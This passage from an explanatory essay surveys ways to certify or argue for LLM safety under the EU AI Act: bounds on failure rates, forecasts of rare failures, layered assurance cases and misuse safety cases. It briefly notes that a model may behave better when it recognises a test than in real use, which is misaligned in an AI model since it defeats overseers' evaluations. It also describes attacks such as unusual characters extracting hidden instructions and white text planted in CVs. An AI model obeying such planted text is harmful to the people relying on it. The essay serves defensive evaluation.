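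The same instructions can take an enormous number of forms, though, and the certificate limits the probability of each one separately. To keep their total probability below one in a million, the guide would have to give all the 50-token versions together a probability below about 8 × 10⁻³⁷, which nobody could confirm by sampling. The method also requires the model to stay within a particular subject, so it can help a company that turns a general-purpose model into a tax adviser, but not the developer who has to assess the general-purpose model under Article 55.

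### Failure rates over a distribution of prompts

Counting failures avoids most of these difficulties. A tester draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, judges each answer, and calculates a binomial bound on the failure rate. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They added randomly drawn prefixes to questions that differed only in a detail such as the gender of the person described, and bounded how often the answers showed bias.

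In 2025, Chaudhary and colleagues extended the approach to whole conversations. They linked related questions in a network and used random paths through it as conversations, so that each question led naturally to the next. For the worst model, they found with high confidence that at least 70% of conversations from one distribution produced a catastrophic answer. A lower bound like this could be more useful to a regulator than an upper bound, because it shows that a model fails often under stated conditions.

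Upper bounds are less reassuring at the scale of a popular chatbot. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%, so a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 300,000 times a day. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to predict such rare failures. They estimated each test prompt's probability of producing a bad answer, measured how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts are not upper bounds, because they rely on a pattern continuing beyond the data, as does the bell curve in Levy and Perl's 2026 proposal.

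As with images, such figures don't hold against an attacker, who can choose prompts from outside the distribution. Researchers have often defeated published defences for language models by testing them harder than the developers had. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use, which weakens any inference from test results, including a statistical bound.

### Assurance cases

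A provider that cannot prove its model safe can still use an assurance case to explain why the evidence justifies releasing it. An assurance case breaks a claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and records the objections. ISO/PAS 8800 requires this kind of argument for road vehicles, and engineers also use assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants.

Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks on a language model will succeed, so they judge a system by how well it copes with them. They divide the safeguards into five layers: limits on who can use the system, filters on prompts, the model's own training, filters on answers, and help for users in checking those answers. A sixth layer monitors the others and updates the argument when someone finds a new attack.

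Their companion paper, *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024), works through an example in which unusual characters make a model produce profanity or reveal hidden instructions. The developer first blocks the characters that cause the most trouble, then refines the filter by testing how combinations affect the model, and may finally retrain the model. Each step supports the claim that the system resists such attacks, and each known gap stays in the argument as a counterclaim. The paper acknowledges that people still have to build these arguments by hand, which makes the arguments hard to keep up to date.

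Several layers of defense can give a false sense of security. If each of five layers stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were independent, only one attack in 100,000 would get through. If the same attacks defeated every layer, one in ten would get through. An assurance case therefore needs tests of the whole system as well as each layer.

The later paper *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who hires testers to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer uses the result to model how many would-be attackers would give up, and repeats the estimate while the product is in use. This produces an estimate of misuse risk, which is closer to what Article 55 concerns than a certified number of tokens. But the estimate depends on assumptions about attackers' skills and patience that are much harder to check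 than a proof.

The Code of Practice requires something similar without using the term. Before release, the provider must explain to the AI Office in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A certificate could support part of that justification. For example, a provider could use erase-and-check to show that adding tokens to a harmful prompt its filter recognises cannot get that prompt past the filter. It could then present separate evidence about paraphrases, long conversations and harmful prompts that the filter misses.

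The evidence can be much stronger when a company uses the model for one task. For a system that translates programs from Python to C, Momcilovic and colleagues propose running software tests on the translated code to estimate how much the safeguards cover. A CV sorter built on a language model has only a few possible answers, so its provider can at least define what counts as a changed decision. The provider can also deal with hidden white text in a CV without a certificate, by converting each page to an image and extracting only the text a person could see.
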